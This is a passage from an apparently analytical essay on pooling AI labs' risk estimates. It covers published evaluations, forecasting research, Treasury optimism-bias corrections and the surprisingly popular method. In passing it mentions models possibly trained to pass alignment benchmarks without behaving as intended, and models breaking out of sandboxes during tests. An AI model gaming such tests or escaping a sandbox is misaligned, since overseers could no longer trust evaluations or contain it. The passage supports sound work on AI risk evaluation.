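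She expects several benefits. Companies would learn about one another's practices in enough detail to replicate them, which competitors find difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists could help set standards. Their incentives differ from those of a lab's staff, because a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain much less from faster development. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, because anyone could check their reasoning.

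The main gain for a pool would come at the step where findings are turned into a rating. A reader who had the findings could weigh them herself, without the small, one-sided distortions of motivated reasoning. She could also see which tests two labs had in common and count those tests only once.

She could not remove an error in the findings themselves. Cotra gives the example of alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Companies report results on them, but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Suppose that three quarters of the labs' bias of −1.61 comes from generous interpretation and the rest from tests like these. Estimates from outsiders who reread the same evidence without generosity would still centre on 3.4%.

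Outsiders' errors would also have much in common with the labs'. If all the correlated noise in the running example came from the evidence, every outsider who relied on that evidence would share the noise, and the effective number would stay below 1.67 however many joined. Publishing the evidence addresses bias in how people read it, but correlated noise in the evidence itself calls for new tests, preferably ones that fail in different ways from the old ones.

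Cotra accepts that evaluators can't be fully transparent, because they have limited time and have to redact commercial secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

### Forecasts that resolve soon

As long as nobody learns the true risk, an observer can't tell whether the labs' estimates are low because the risk is low or because the labs share an optimistic bias. The outcomes of smaller events are known quickly. Before each release, the labs could forecast whether users will defeat a particular safeguard within a month, or whether the model will break out of its sandbox during the next round of tests. After enough of these forecasts had resolved, an observer could see whether the labs tend to underestimate these risks and by how much.

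Detecting a shared bias in estimates of rare events takes many questions. Suppose the labs put the chance of each of a hundred unrelated incidents at 2%. If they are right, about two will happen. If they understate the odds fivefold, the real chance is 9.3% and about nine will happen. Treating six or more incidents as a sign of bias would catch the fivefold error 91% of the time and wrongly flag unbiased labs 1.5% of the time.

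*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses resolved forecasts to split error into bias, lack of information and noise. It illustrates these with a game in which a forecaster predicts whether two fair coin tosses will both land heads, which has a probability of 25%.

- A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% or 0%. Her forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects partial information.
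- If someone tells her the result of an unrelated toss and she mistakes it for the first one, she will also say 50% or 0%. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.
- If she has no information and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will always say 36%, which is bias.

Separating noise from bias requires forecasts of many events. The researchers used forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The questions had yes-or-no answers and stayed open for at most 180 days, and the researchers examined forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They compared groups of forecasters on between 87 and 191 questions. Some forecasters had received training in probabilistic reasoning, some worked in teams that debated their predictions, and others were "superforecasters",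 the top 2% from the previous year, working together.

The next table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) for each pair of groups and how much of the first group's score each mechanism removed.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
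| Untrained forecasters, alone and in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained forecasters, alone and in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise fell in every comparison, even after training designed to reduce bias. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The superforecasters also appeared less biased than ordinary trained teams, but the model's probability for this was only 73%. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues apply the same split to methods of combining forecasts. Simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, as the theory predicts. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduce bias and extract more information. But markets correct errors because traders expect a payout when they are right, and a trader who correctly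 bet on a global catastrophe would have little chance of collecting.

The result on teams suggests that the labs' estimators might do better to argue with one another before pooling their figures. The organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, and Satopää and colleagues credit these instructions for part of the effect. But the forecasters had nothing to gain from their bias, which in most groups was to overestimate the chance of any change to the status quo. Discussion may be less effective against optimism that benefits everyone taking part, and it could also make the labs' remaining errors more alike.

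Scoring can also create bias. About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams by pushing their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were competing for first place. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% gets a slightly better score whenever it doesn't happen. Over ten such questions, she would beat an honest rival about 60% of the time, which is the chance that none of the events occurs, although her expected score is worse. Ranking labs on their forecasts of rare incidents would reward the same behaviour. Incident counts also depend on who counts, and Anthropic's own search missed one incident for months.

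The larger difficulty is that a bias measured on incidents may not carry over to catastrophes. Satopää and colleagues caution that their results apply to one class of events, changes to the status quo. Labs that know their incident forecasts will be tested within weeks also have a reason to be careful that they lack when estimating the risk of catastrophe.

Even if the exercise measured the labs' bias on incidents exactly, it would help little unless that bias closely resembled their bias on catastrophes. For example, an observer might think the labs' bias on catastrophes could go either way, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and then learn that the labs understate the odds of incidents exactly fivefold. If she expects the two biases to have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, she should correct a pooled risk of 1.04% to 4.3%. If she expects a correlation of 0.5, she should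 correct it only to 2.3%. Her remaining uncertainty about the risk, also measured as a standard deviation in log-odds, would fall from 0.79 after hearing from five labs to 0.68 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

### A fixed correction from past errors

The UK government corrects for optimism without asking what causes it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), a guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to adjust at the start for a systematic tendency to underestimate the cost and duration of projects and overestimate their benefits. A public body should base the adjustment on its own average forecast errors and those of similar bodies, but may use generic values if it has no such evidence.

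HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives the generic values for capital costs, relying on a 2002 study of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

| Type of project | Starting uplift | Aim by contract award |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

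The starting uplift is the average overrun for past projects of that type at the outline stage. Officials can lower it as they deal with the causes, but only with clear and independently verified evidence. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a non-standard civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million and an uplift of £66 million. The officials then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it, which raises the basic cost to £110 million and reduces the uplift to £36 million.

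A pool could borrow this procedure by multiplying the labs' pooled odds by a standard factor and reducing the factor only after outsiders had confirmed that a safeguard worked. This would put the burden of proof on the labs and correct the error that averaging leaves in place.

The Treasury can calculate its factors from the final costs of finished roads and hospitals. There is no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one, and the Treasury's table shows why borrowing a factor from another field is risky. Its uplift for equipment and leading-edge development is more than eight times its uplift for standard buildings, so a factor taken from familiar projects could be far too small for a new technology. A lab that knew its odds would be multiplied by five could also divide them by five before reporting, whereas in construction the final costs would reveal such an adjustment.

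The Treasury has also had to deal with missing data. Mott MacDonald could not recommend sound figures for shortfalls in benefits, so the guidance tells officials to calculate a switching value instead, the point at which a change in an assumption would reverse the decision. A pool's switching value is simple to calculate. If the labs' pooled risk is 0.3% and the limit is 1%, the step is over the limit if the labs understate the odds more than 3.4-fold. The question is then whether a 3.4-fold understatement is plausible, which it would be in the running example, although the calculation doesn't show how biased the labs are.

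### Asking the labs to predict one another

Each lab could also predict how the others will vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses such predictions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more popular than people expected.

Their leading example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect others to get it wrong. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally confident.

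Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most relevant to the labs. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. The method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

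Something similar could happen with votes on danger. In the earlier case, 90% of steps are safe, and each lab recognises a safe step 95% of the time but a dangerous one only 40% of the time. Suppose the labs don't realise they are optimistic and believe each lab recognises a dangerous step 91% of the time. A lab that votes "safe" would then expect about 6% of votes to be "dangerous", and a lab that votes "dangerous" would expect about 63%. If one lab in five votes "dangerous", the labs predict an average of 17% "dangerous" votes. The actual share is 20%, so "dangerous" is the surprisingly popular answer.

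With five labs, the method would therefore work like a rule that a single objection stops the step, with the same false alarms. It would do far better in a much larger pool with independent votes. The share voting "dangerous" would settle near 40% for dangerous steps and 5% for safe ones, and the 14% threshold set by the labs' predictions would separate the two.

The method recovers knowledge that a minority has and the majority lacks. It may also draw on what the labs know about each other, because a lab that doesn't notice its own optimism might still expect its rivals to be optimistic and predict their votes accordingly. Unlike a prediction market, it doesn't need a known outcome, so it can handle questions about catastrophic risk that events will never settle.

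Asking labs to predict one another's votes can't recover information that no lab has. If every lab unknowingly understates a risk fivefold, their votes and predictions will match those of unbiased labs assessing a risk one-fifth as large, so the method will give the same verdict in both cases. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method always depends on the evidence respondents have, and that misleading evidence can make the best-supported answer wrong.

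A small pool is also easy to manipulate. In the case with one vote for "dangerous" among five, any lab that voted "safe" could reverse the verdict by predicting 25% instead of 6%. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers so that honesty is the best strategy. To work on a lab with a model to release, the reward would have to be worth more to the lab than releasing the model.
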